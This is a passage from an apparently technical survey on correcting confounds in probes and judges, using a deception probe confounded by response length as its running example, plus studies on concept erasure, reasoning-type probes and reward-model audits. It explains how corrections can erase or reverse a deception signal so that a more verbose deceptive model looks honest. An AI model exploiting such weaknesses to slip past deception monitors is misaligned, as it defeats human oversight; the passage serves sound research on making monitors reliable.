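| Noisy (λ = 0, σ² = 1) | 0.40 | T + 0.4C − 0.4u | 0.87 | 20% |
| Leaking (λ = 0.5, σ² = 0) | 1.04 | 0.48T − 0.24C | 0.89 | 82% |
| Leaking and noisy (λ = 0.5, σ² = 1) | 0.58 | 0.71T + 0.22C − 0.58u | 0.75 | 46% |

Noise leads to under-correction because it makes the proxy a poorer predictor, so the slope is too small and half of the confound remains. With normally distributed variables, the noisy proxy leaves half of the variance of C unexplained, so by the error theorem the error should be 0.64/2 = 0.32. This matches the combined variance of the two unwanted terms in the residual, 0.16 + 0.16. A noisy proxy without leakage can't reduce the correlation with T, as long as there are enough data to estimate the slope well, because the whole signal stays in the residual while the other variation shrinks.

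Leakage causes over-correction. The proxy with λ = 0.5 removes 52% of the signal and reverses the effect of length. The corrected readout still ranks responses better than the raw one, but comparing its averages is misleading. If two models are equally deceptive but one writes responses a standard deviation longer, that model scores 0.24 lower and looks more honest. If two models differ by 1 in deception and write responses of the same length, the corrected difference is only 0.48.

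When the proxy has no noise, the residual simplifies to

S − bP = (1 − λβ) / (1 + λ²) × (T − λC)

The absolute correlation with T is now 1/√(1 + λ²), compared with 1/√(1 + β²) for the raw readout, so the correction helps only if λ is smaller than β. At λ = 1 the correlation is 0.71, below the original 0.78. At λ = 1/β = 1.25 the proxy is exactly 1.25 times the readout, so subtracting the prediction leaves nothing. When λ is above 1.25, the signal has the wrong sign, and deceptive responses score lower than honest ones.

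The last row of the table shows that noise and leakage can be harmful together even when each is tolerable alone. With σ² = 1, the correction becomes harmful at λ ≈ 0.42 instead of 0.8. Averaging ten such proxies with independent noise would raise the correlation from 0.75 to 0.83, but averaging more could not raise it above 0.89, the value for a noise-free leaking proxy, because every proxy leaks.

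The absorbed variance is also a poor guide to the size of the confound. Length accounts for 39% of the variance in S throughout, but the noisy proxy absorbs 20% and the leaking one 82%. A researcher who saw only S and P in the leaking case could reasonably conclude that length accounts for 82% of the variance in S and that the proxy measures only length. If the variables are normally distributed, that explanation fits the data as well as the true one, so λ is not identified.

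A better coefficient can make a leaking proxy usable. In a paired edit that adds one standard deviation of length, P rises by 1 and S by 0.8, so the right coefficient is 0.8 instead of the fitted 1.04. Subtracting 0.8P leaves 0.6T, which is smaller than the original signal but free of length. For the noisy proxy without leakage, the true coefficient works worse than the fitted slope. Subtracting 0.8P leaves T − 0.8u, which correlates with T at 0.78, compared with 0.87 when using the fitted slope.

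### Shared noise

A co-located proxy has one advantage over an independent measurement, in that it can share the readout's noise. For example, an LLM judge may score everything slightly higher on one run than on another. If it grades deceptiveness and length in the same run, the shift affects both scores.

Suppose the same fluctuation v, with variance 1, appears in S = T + 0.8C + v and in P = C + v. The raw readout's correlation with T is 0.62, and removing length with an exact token count raises it only to 0.71. Regressing S on the co-located proxy P leaves T − 0.1C + 0.1v, which has a correlation of 0.99 with T. The slope is 0.9, so it no longer estimates β = 0.8, but the correction still works very well because it also removes most of the noise. Half-sibling regression exploits this kind of shared noise.

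The benefit depends on the fluctuation pushing the readout and the proxy in the same direction. If P = C − v, the slope is −0.1 and the residual is T + 0.9C + 0.9v, which is barely better than the raw readout.

The target can also have opposite signs in the two readings, as with the "Yes." and "No." readings in *Telling FIBS*. If one answer is a lie, the other is usually true. In the linear model the two readings are T + 0.8C and −T + 0.8C. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2T, so the large target component in the second reading strengthens the signal. Choosing the coefficient by regression would weaken the signal. The fitted slope is −0.22, and the residual's correlation with T is only 0.62, compared with 0.78 for the first reading alone. The design of the two readings justifies subtracting them one for one, but the regression doesn't take that design into account.

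### Electrodes near the eyes

Leakage is a familiar problem in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity as small voltages on the scalp. The front and back of the eyeball differ in electrical charge, so blinks and eye movements produce voltages that can be much larger than those from the brain. A traditional remedy is to place electrodes near the eyes, predict each scalp recording from their signals, and subtract the prediction. But the front of the brain is close to the eyes, so those electrodes also pick up brain activity, and the subtraction removes some of it from the scalp recordings.

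This can be hard to notice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose eye activity C contributes three times as much as brain activity T to a scalp electrode (β = 3), and T contributes a tenth as much as C to the electrode near the eyes (λ = 0.1). Without noise, the residual is 0.69(T − 0.1C). Its correlation with brain activity is 0.995, up from 0.32 before the correction. A plot of the corrected recording would look excellent, even though the correction removed 31% of the brain signal.

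The loss may not matter when studying the timing of brain activity, but it does when comparing the strength of that activity between electrodes or groups of people, since leakage may differ between them. Less leakage is needed to eliminate the signal when the confound is strong. With β = 3, the signal vanishes at λ = 0.33, compared with 1.25 in the deception example.

### Output confidence as a control

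In studies of language models, a convenient proxy is the model's own confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, asked whether activations in the middle layers of a model reveal which of its predictions are poor. The measure of a poor prediction is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. There were two controls. One was confidence, the probability of the model's top choice for the next token, and the other was the norm, or overall size, of the activation vector. The procedure was:

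1. Regress the loss at each token on confidence and norm.
2. Label each token by whether its loss is higher than the regression predicts.
3. Train a linear probe on the activations to predict this label.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, first as it is and then after removing from both whatever the controls predict (a partial correlation).

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the controls absorbed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average. An earlier version of the paper gave 57.7% across 13 models. Carmichael describes most of what such probes find as "output confidence in disguise". These are the correlations that remain under different controls:

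| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Confidence accounts for nearly all of the effect, so the interpretation of the result depends on what kind of variable confidence is. The model computes its confidence after the last layer, while the probe reads an earlier one, so confidence can't be a confound in the sense of affecting the readout. The activations affect the output probabilities, which in turn affect the loss. Confidence summarises those probabilities, so controlling for it partly blocks the path from the activations to the loss the probe is supposed to predict. In that sense confidence is a mediator, though between the activations and the loss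 rather than between the target and the readout.

The loss that the probe is trained to predict also depends on the model's confidence. If the model's top choice is correct, the loss is the negative logarithm of its confidence, which is 0.11 at a confidence of 0.9. If the top choice is wrong at that confidence, the other tokens share the remaining probability of 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.3. Even a perfect probe's predictions would therefore be related to confidence.

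The 60.3% therefore doesn't measure contamination. For example, a hypothetical probe that responds only to the target, plus noise with three times the target's variance, has a correlation of 0.50 with the target. If confidence has a correlation of 0.9 with the target, controlling for it reduces the probe's correlation by 51%, to 0.24, even though the probe doesn't respond separately to confidence.

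The controlled figure is still useful because it measures how much the probe adds to what a monitor can already read from the model's output. The top probability alone is too weak a control for that purpose. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, and if those probabilities were correct, the average loss at a token would equal the entropy. Adding entropy as a control cut the correlation that remained after the first controls by 27% in GPT-2, 57% in Qwen and 67% in the small Pythia model, so much of that correlation reflected information already available from the output.

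Carmichael also tried a stricter control, a small neural network trained on last-layer activations to predict the loss. A correlation of 0.140 remained in GPT-2 and 0.137 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but almost none remained in Llama 3.1 8B. This network would be a terrible proxy for a confound, because it is trained to capture as much of the target as possible. It is an appropriate test of redundancy, however, and gives the best evidence in the paper that some middle layers contain information about errors that is hard to recover from the last layer.

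Further checks make it unlikely that the procedure creates this correlation by itself. In GPT-2, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the probe trained on real labels. Fitting the first regression on separate documents changed the results by at most 0.017 in the four models tested. These checks are evidence that some signal remains, but they don't test whether the absorbed part was a confound.

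The practical gain was small. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and let the probe and the confidence score each flag 10% of tokens. In GPT-2, the probe caught 10.8% of all errors after confidence had missed them, while a random ranking would have caught 8.1%. With 20% flagged, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. On three question-answering tasks, also with 20% flagged, the probe's figure was 10.9 to 13.4% in seven of nine combinations of task and model. But Carmichael computed no random baseline for those tasks, so it's unclear whether the probes added anything there.

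None of this applies directly to a deception probe. Confidence isn't part of the definition of deception, so a probe that responds to it could well be confounded. But if lying makes a model less confident in its next token, controlling for confidence would remove part of the evidence of lying.

### Projecting out the main direction of variation

A direction in the activations can also serve as a proxy. A researcher finds the direction in which activations vary most among responses with the same label, then removes that component before using the probe. This appears to avoid leakage, because responses with the same label should be equally deceptive, so their differences must come from something else.

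It can still remove signal. As before, let deception shift the activations by Tu and length by Cv. Take u to have size 1, let u·v = 0.8, and let the probe use the direction u, which gives the readout T + 0.8C. If length varies most within each class, the main direction is that of v. Projecting it out removes length completely, but the signal shrinks to

(1 − 0.64/|v|²)T

where |v| is the size of v. The signal shrinks because u and v overlap, so deceptive responses also score higher along v. In terms of the proxy model, λ is 0.8/|v|². If |v| is 1.5, 72% of the signal remains. If |v| is 1, only 36% remains, and if |v| is 0.8, the two directions coincide and the projection removes everything.

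A smaller signal matters once there is noise. With noise of variance 1 in every direction, the original probe's correlation with T is 0.62. Projection raises it to 0.65 if |v| is 1.5 but lowers it to 0.51 if |v| is 1. So projection can improve one model's probe and worsen another's, even if length affects both equally.

The main direction may also be the target itself. Responses labelled deceptive could range from a small omission to a complete fabrication, and if that is the largest difference among them, the projection deletes the signal. In other cases the main direction is unrelated to the probe, and removing it changes nothing. Comparing the probe's direction before and after the projection shows how much the projection removed, but a large change could equally mean that the probe was mostly confound or that the projection took out the signal.

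Kepler's official software also removed main directions of variation, but it computed them from a selected set of stars whose brightness changed little, as *The unpopular Package* describes. A probe researcher could likewise compute the main direction from ordinary text that varies in length but contains no deception. That would keep variation in deception from defining the direction, but it wouldn't help with the overlap between u and v.

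### Proxies for the target

A researcher can also use a proxy for the target instead of the confound, as long as the confound doesn't affect it. For a judge that grades programs, this proxy could be the share of automated tests each program passes, since the code's length and formatting don't affect the test results.

This second kind of proxy can be written as M = T + κC + u, where κ is its own response to the confound. Regressing S on M and keeping the residual would remove the target. M can instead serve as a noisy label. The difference S − M is (β − κ)C − u, so regressing it on length gives the slope β − κ. If κ is zero, the slope is the correct 0.8, as with true labels. If M is a second judge with a length bias of 0.3, the slope is 0.5 and the corrected readout still contains 0.3C.

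The two kinds of proxy fail in different ways:

| | Proxy for the confound | Proxy for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Must not contain | The target | The confound |
| If it does | The correction removes signal | The correction leaves the shared bias in place |
| Noise in the proxy | Leaves part of the confound | Makes the slope less precise, but not biased |

The property in the last row is a considerable advantage for target proxies, because more data can compensate for their noise. This holds only if M rises one for one with T or length is unrelated to deception.

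Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, use target proxies for a problem outside AI. Records of disaster losses in US counties depend on the actual damage but also on how well each county collects data. Satellite measurements of changes in land cover can indicate damage without depending on the county's reporting. In their model, the reported loss is the true loss plus a fixed amount α wherever reporting is biased. The method has three steps:

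1. A neural network summarises the satellite data and other proxies as an estimate of each county's actual conditions.
2. A second network uses this summary and the reported loss to estimate which counties have biased reports.
3. The method matches each apparently biased county with apparently unbiased ones in similar conditions and averages the differences in reported loss, which gives α.

On artificial data, the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 1.29 when the true α was 1, and from 7.6 to 9.2 when it was 10. With α at 10, even the largest samples, of 10,000 items, gave 7.9 to 9.2, so the shortfall isn't just sampling error. Sorting mistakes in the second step could explain it. If a tenth of the items in each group belong in the other, the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 to 8.

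Vishnubhatla and colleagues also added known biases to data from two real randomised trials. The method's estimates were 1.5 to 1.9 for a bias of 1, and 6.5 to 7.8 for a bias of 10. They call the results accurate for one of the trials, a health insurance experiment, but its estimates for a bias of 10 were only 7.5 to 7.8, so a correction based on them would leave over a fifth of the bias in place.

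The application to real disaster records is much weaker evidence. It has no ground truth, and because it uses the absolute value of each difference between matched counties, ordinary variation between counties would produce a positive "bias" even if every report were correct. The paper also gives two answers for the type of disaster with the most reporting bias, floods in the text and wildfires in a figure caption.

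### Measuring the confound independently

If the confound is length, a token count avoids most of these difficulties. It carries no information about deception unless length and deception are really correlated, and that correlation would distort the fitted slope as it does in residualization. But the readout may respond to something other than the number of tokens. A probe might respond to the number of sentences, and a judge to how long an answer is compared with what the question needs.

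Let r be the correlation between the token count and the property that the readout actually responds to, and let both be unrelated to deception. Regressing the readout on the count leaves an error with variance β²(1 − r²). With β = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the corrected readout's correlation with T is 0.94. A noise-free co-located proxy does equally well if its leakage λ is 0.35, and better if it leaks less. A slightly leaky proxy can therefore beat an imperfect external measure for ranking responses. For comparing averages, the external measure is usually safer because it preserves the whole signal, while the proxy with λ = 0.35 keeps only 64% of it.

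A high correlation with the token count is only weak evidence that a co-located proxy leaves the signal intact. The leaking proxy C + 0.5T has a correlation of 0.89 with C, and it still removes half of the signal. The activation component that tracks length in *Confidently Deceptive* could have the same problem, however closely it follows the token count.

The two measurements can work better together. Dividing the covariance of the readout and the token count by the covariance of the proxy and the token count gives β, regardless of the proxy's leakage or noise. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. With the leaking proxy, subtracting 0.8P leaves 0.6T, the same result as with a paired edit. The token count doesn't need to match the confound closely, but it does have to be unrelated to deception and to the proxy's noise. If deceptive responses tend to be longer, the estimate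 of β is too high, and the researcher needs a paired edit or labels instead.

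## Correcting hidden states: controls that coincide with the label

Most of the corrections so far adjust a score that a probe or judge has already produced. A researcher with access to the model can instead remove the confound from the activations (hidden states) and train a new probe on what remains. The new probe can't use the confound linearly. However, if the confound and the label coincide in the data, the removal deletes every linear trace of both, so the new probe's failure doesn't show which one the original probe was using.

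### Adjusting the score or the activations

For an existing linear probe, adjusting the hidden states has the same effect as adjusting the probe's score. Suppose we predict each number in the activation vector from response length and subtract the prediction. Because the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, this subtracts exactly as much from the score as residualizing it directly would.

The difference appears when the researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations. If the old probe relied mostly on length, its score contains little signal after the correction, but a new probe may detect deception using other directions.

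*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting a regression also requires the confound's value for every new item. Linear concept erasure deletes fixed directions from the activations, so it needs the confound's values only for the data used to find those directions.

### How linear concept erasure works

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

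1. Train a linear classifier to predict the confound from the activations.
2. Delete the component of the activations that lies along the classifier's direction.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none can predict the confound.

One round is usually not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information, and the repeated rounds add up to a large change in the activations. *LEACE* (2023) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from the activations of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions.

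LEACE relies on the theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of that property. To make the averages equal, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions in which the averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations the least.

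The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the edit, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover the property. It also doesn't ensure that information about the target survives. The smallest possible edit often preserves other information. For example, when *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But even the smallest edit that removes the confound can remove much of the information about the target.

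### What happens to a correlated target

Take the running example, in which deception shifts the activations by Tu and length shifts them by Cv. As long as u and v point in different directions, a linear probe can find a direction at right angles to v and measure deception perfectly, whatever the correlation ρ between the two properties. Without noise, LEACE for length leaves

(T − ρC)u

This is residualization again, and training a new probe doesn't help because nothing else remains. Suppose half of the responses are long and half are deceptive, with ρ = 0.6. Then 80% of long responses are deceptive, and so are 20% of short ones. The best linear readout changes as follows:

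| Response | Share of the data | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, deceptive | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Short, deceptive | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Long, honest | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Short, honest | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

Long and short responses now have the same average, zero, as LEACE guarantees. But erasure has removed signal, shrinking the gap between the two most common kinds of response from 2 to 0.8. It has also left part of the confound in place, since length still affects the score among equally deceptive responses.

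He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear readouts when the two properties are correlated. A perfect readout of deception averages 0.6 for long responses and −0.6 for short ones, but LEACE requires the two averages to be equal. Under their simplest assumptions, with noise of standard deviation 1, the AUROC for deception would fall from 0.92 to 0.79 in this example.

Chance accuracy is therefore the wrong goal when researchers test whether length is still detectable. Someone who knew only whether each response was deceptive could guess its length correctly 80% of the time, so classifier accuracy no better than 50% after the correction is a sign of over-correction.

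He and colleagues propose making the averages equal within each value of the target instead. In the example, this removes the difference between long and short responses among deceptive responses and, separately, among honest ones, which deletes v and leaves deception readable. They tested their method on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the confound was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost under LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the method left about as much information about the tube as LEACE did.

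This remedy needs labels for both properties and examples of all four combinations. It also gets harder as u and v become more alike. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a linear edit that deletes one direction and preserves another must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the cosine between the two directions. The minimum is 1.7 when r is 0.8 and 7.1 when r is 0.99, and no such edit exists when the directions are the same.

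Another method, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), keeps LEACE's guarantee and preserves the covariance between the activations and the target. This helps if the researcher doesn't retrain the probe. According to He and colleagues, a linear probe retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either method. The newer method also requires the two properties to have different covariances with the activations, so it can't be used on data where they coincide.

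### A probe for types of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied data of that kind in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether a language model represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction applies a rule to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of observations.

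They gave Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers, 250 questions of each type. Every type came from its own benchmark:

| Type of reasoning | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0, logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI, choosing an explanation for two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

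Sahoo and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a logistic-regression probe to predict the type of reasoning. The probe's cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 was 100%. The three sets of activations also formed clearly separate clusters.

They then predicted the activations from three features: the benchmark each question came from, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted this prediction from the activations and retrained the probe, its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven" and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

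### When the control is the label

The benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same variable in these data. Every LogiQA question has the label "deductive", and no other question does. A regression on three benchmark indicators predicts the average activation vector of each benchmark, which is also the average for each type of reasoning. Subtracting these predictions makes the three averages equal, except for small differences that the ridge penalty may leave. By the theorem behind LEACE, the activations then contain no information that a linear probe can use to predict the type of reasoning.

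The result would have been the same whatever had caused the original differences:

| What separates the three sets of activations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Only format | 100% | about 33% |
| Only reasoning | 100% | about 33% |
| Both | 100% | about 33% |

The fall to chance is therefore not evidence that the readout reflects format rather than reasoning. In the running example, this happens when ρ = 1, because (T − ρC)u is then zero.

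Sahoo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the benchmark. Its accuracy was 100% before the correction and about 33.5% after it. This repeats the test for reasoning type, since the two sets of labels are the same under different names, but the drop in accuracy shows how much the correction removed. If the model represented the types of reasoning perfectly and the regression had removed only format, a probe could still predict the benchmark every time from the remaining activations.

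The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the benchmark indicators may remove genuine signal. It suggests regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but these controls could remove genuine signal too. All the questions with two options are abductive, so removing that feature removes the average difference between abduction and the other two types. Response length may itself depend on how the model reasons.

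Two smaller checks also don't settle whether the probe detects differences in reasoning. When Sahoo and colleagues left out the two-option questions, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the separation to vocabulary, syntax and subject matter, but a difference in reasoning would produce the same result. In the second check, a classifier using only the number of options reached 33.3%, which is chance, though they take it as a sign that the feature partly separates the types. The feature should allow 66.7%, since a classifier could get all the abductive questions right and guess between the other two types.

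Their best argument for format is that many ARC questions probably need a mixture of reasoning types, so some of the "inductive" labels are wrong. A probe that responded only to the reasoning each question requires wouldn't match those labels, so it couldn't reach 100% accuracy. This is good evidence that the probe used something about the benchmark, although the activations may also represent the type of reasoning. A count of the mislabelled questions would strengthen the argument.

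Format is still a very plausible explanation, given how easily Devbunova's two-cell probe learned format instead of evaluation context. Sahoo and colleagues are also right that 100% accuracy on such data can't show that a model has separate representations for types of reasoning. The design of the data is enough to establish this, without any regression. Their stronger claim, that the model has no such representations, needs other evidence.

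### Written reasoning and steering

Sahoo and colleagues offer two further experiments. In the first, they wrote a description of each of the three types of reasoning, such as applying a known rule in strict logical steps. They used the model's last-layer activations to compare each of its written answers with the descriptions, and assigned the answer the type whose description was most similar. The assigned type matched the benchmark's type in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

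However, they had said beforehand that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. If all 750 answers count, 42.5% is about 319 matches, compared with 250 expected by chance. The standard error is about 13, so the difference is more than five standard errors, and by their own criterion this is evidence of adaptation.

It is weak evidence, because answers about logic passages may share only vocabulary with the deductive description. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Nobody has shown that similarity to these descriptions can identify a type of reasoning, so 42.5% could reflect a uniform strategy or a poor measure. Testing the method on answers that people had already classified would help distinguish these explanations.

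The second experiment used steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it generates an answer. Sahoo and colleagues took questions the model had answered wrongly and steered it from one type of reasoning towards another, using the difference between the average activation vectors for the two types. This corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random vectors of the same size. Five of the random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives p = 6/21, or 0.286.

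The experiment included at most 15 questions, so the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result could be significant only if the targeted direction outperformed every random one. This test could easily miss a real effect. It also measured whether answers became correct, which needn't happen when a model changes its type of reasoning. For the share of answers that changed type, the paper reports only that the targeted and random directions were "comparable".

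Even in a larger experiment, the steering vector would contain everything that distinguishes the two benchmarks, because it is the difference between the average activations for LogiQA and αNLI. If steering failed, the reason could be that the vector consists mostly of format, or that the model doesn't use that part of its activations to choose how to reason.

### An experiment that could decide

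The remedy is to break the link between benchmark and type, as in a 2×2 design. Each source should supply several types of reasoning, and each type should come from several sources. Suppose that both properties shift the activations along one direction, with these invented averages:

| | Logic puzzles | Science questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Inductive | 2 | 0 | −2 |
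| Abductive | 1 | −1 | −3 |

A study with one source per type has only the diagonal cells, which average 3, 0 and −3. Subtracting each source's average leaves zero everywhere. With all nine cells, the sources average 2, 0 and −2, and subtracting these leaves 1, 0 and −1 for the three types in every column. If reasoning had no effect, every cell in a column would be the same and the subtraction would leave zero.

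To build such a data set, a researcher could write a set of facts and ask three four-option questions about it: what must follow, which general rule fits, and what best explains an observation. The wording of these questions could become a new confound, so each type needs many phrasings. People should also check which type of reasoning each question requires.

The researcher would then train the probe on some sources and phrasings and test it on others. High accuracy on a new source would be good evidence that the probe had learned something about the type of reasoning, since it couldn't have recognised the source. Accuracy at chance would show that this probe had found no linear direction shared between sources. The model could still represent reasoning types nonlinearly or at another layer.

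Sahoo and colleagues propose similar work, including building benchmarks with identical formats and probing for the subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA. Probing for the subtypes would take less work because the questions already exist, but it would cover only one source.

### Removal at lower correlations

Concept removal can also destroy the target when the confound and the target overlap only partly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) traces the problem to the classifier that INLP trains in its first step. The paper proves that this classifier can put weight on the target even when the activations hold the confound and the target in separate dimensions and the confound's own dimensions predict it perfectly.

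A classifier trained to find the widest gap between long and short responses can also pick up deception, even if it already separates the two lengths perfectly. If the long and short responses closest to the boundary also differ in deception, tilting the classifier towards deception widens the gap.

For example, suppose the classifier's direction is 0.8 parts length and 0.6 parts deception. Deleting that direction turns a clean readout of deception, T, into

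0.64T − 0.48C

A deceptive response (T = 1) that is two standard deviations longer than average now scores −0.32, so it looks honest. The correction made the readout depend on length, which it didn't before. If a second classifier can still predict length, the next round deletes the only remaining direction.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. They first trained classifiers that didn't use the confound, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. In one artificial data set, the task was to detect number words and the confound was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance, and did so faster when the correlation was higher.

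On MultiNLI, where the task was to recognise contradictions and the confound was negation words, the classifier ended at chance for every correlation above zero. Stopping the correction early can be worse than not correcting at all. In the sentence-length data, when the two labels agreed in 80% of cases, stopping as accuracy began to fall left a classifier whose predicted probability changed by about 25 points when the researchers edited the length.

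Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in these tests, and retraining it would recover whatever information remained. The proof concerns the directions of trained classifiers, so it doesn't apply directly to LEACE, which computes its directions from averages. But LEACE has a similar problem, as T − ρC shows.

### Measuring what a removal method damages

A removal method can fail by leaving the property in place or by damaging others. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both. Causal probing means editing a property in a model's activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Their measures are:

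- completeness, or how fully the edit removes or changes the intended property
- selectivity, or how little it changes other properties
- reliability, the harmonic mean of the two

Reliability, selectivity and their harmonic mean all run from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean is low if either measure is low. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero reliability, so its harmonic mean is zero.

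Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT as it chose verb forms for sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The edits targeted whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). These are results for the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
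|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | Changes it to the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AlterRep | Changes it to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves activations to the opposite side of each classifier's boundary instead of deleting its direction. Replacing "singular" with "plural" worked much better than removing number altogether.

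Part of this difference may come from the measurement. Canby and colleagues judge the edits with a second set of probes trained on unedited activations. Changing the number in an activation makes it look like that of another ordinary sentence, but removing the number doesn't, because every English subject has one. As they acknowledge, the probes may be unreliable on activations unlike those they were trained on, so a completeness of 0.33 doesn't show that two thirds of the information remained.

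Their method also can't correct data in which the two properties always coincide. They trained the judging probes on a subset of sentences in which the properties are independent, so that the probes wouldn't confuse them. The reasoning data contain no such subset, so a researcher could confirm that the benchmark was no longer detectable but couldn't measure how much of the reasoning signal had been removed with it.

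### Predicting activations from several features

The encoding probe, which Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, introduced for language and speech models, works in the opposite direction from an ordinary probe. It predicts the activations from known features:

1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the activations from all the features together.
2. Measure the share of the activations' variance that it can't explain on new data.
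3. Leave out one feature, refit the regression and measure the unexplained share again.

The increase in unexplained variance when a feature is left out measures what that feature adds beyond the others. These increases are all on the same scale, unlike the accuracies of separate probes. In the speech model wav2vec2, for example, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But at every layer, leaving out the speech sound increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did. The speaker was easier to detect even though it accounted for less of the variance in the activations.

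The encoding probe can also handle partly correlated features. Shen and colleagues used it to test whether models represent grammar or only word identity, which are correlated because many words almost always belong to one part of speech. In both BERT and the speech models, leaving out the grammatical features increased the unexplained variance even with word features still in the regression. They conclude that these models encode grammar beyond word identity.

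That conclusion depends on how well the word features capture the words. Shen and colleagues used standard 100-dimensional word vectors, from which a linear classifier predicted the part of speech only 62.8% of the time. Some of what the grammatical features added may therefore be information about word identity that these vectors missed, just as controlling for a noisy proxy removes only part of a confound. Compressing the vectors to 25 dimensions also reduced their contribution in wav2vec2 to about 57% of its original size. Like an ordinary probe, the method can't show which information a model uses.

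To see what happens as the overlap grows, return to activations of the form Tu + Cv, with u and v at right angles and each of size 1. Leaving out deception loses only the part that length can't predict, which is a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance, and the same holds for length:

| ρ | Variance lost without deception | Variance lost without length | Variance lost without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
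| 0.6 | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At ρ = 1 each property appears to add nothing, because the other can take its place in the regression. The features that Shen and colleagues used overlap far less, so their study doesn't test that case. If a researcher applied the method to the reasoning data, using benchmark and type of reasoning as the features, leaving out both would make a large difference, but leaving out only one would make almost none. The encoding probe couldn't divide the effect between them either, but the researcher could at least tell from this pattern that the two can't be separated in this data.

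## Testing whether a correction worked

A correction can remove a readout's correlation with the confound without improving the readout, so researchers need other evidence that it worked. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, distinguish four claims that people might make about a corrected score:

- The confound affects it less.
- It agrees better with the target on some subset of the data.
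- It is a more valid measure of the target.
- It is more useful for a particular task, such as ranking answers.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a score while another is false.

### Adding comments to code

Paired edits give the most direct evidence for the first claim. Weon and Kang tested how a public reward model from OpenAssistant scored programs against a problem statement. The target was the program's correctness, and the confound was its comments. For each of 353 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, they made four programs: a correct solution, a copy with one small error, and a version of each with added comments and a docstring (a description placed inside the code). They ran the problem's tests on all four. The results are ground truth for correctness, at least for the behaviour the tests cover, and comments can't change them.

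The correction used a cross-fitted regression to predict the reward from nine format features, such as length, comment density and the presence of a docstring, and then subtracted the prediction from the reward.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
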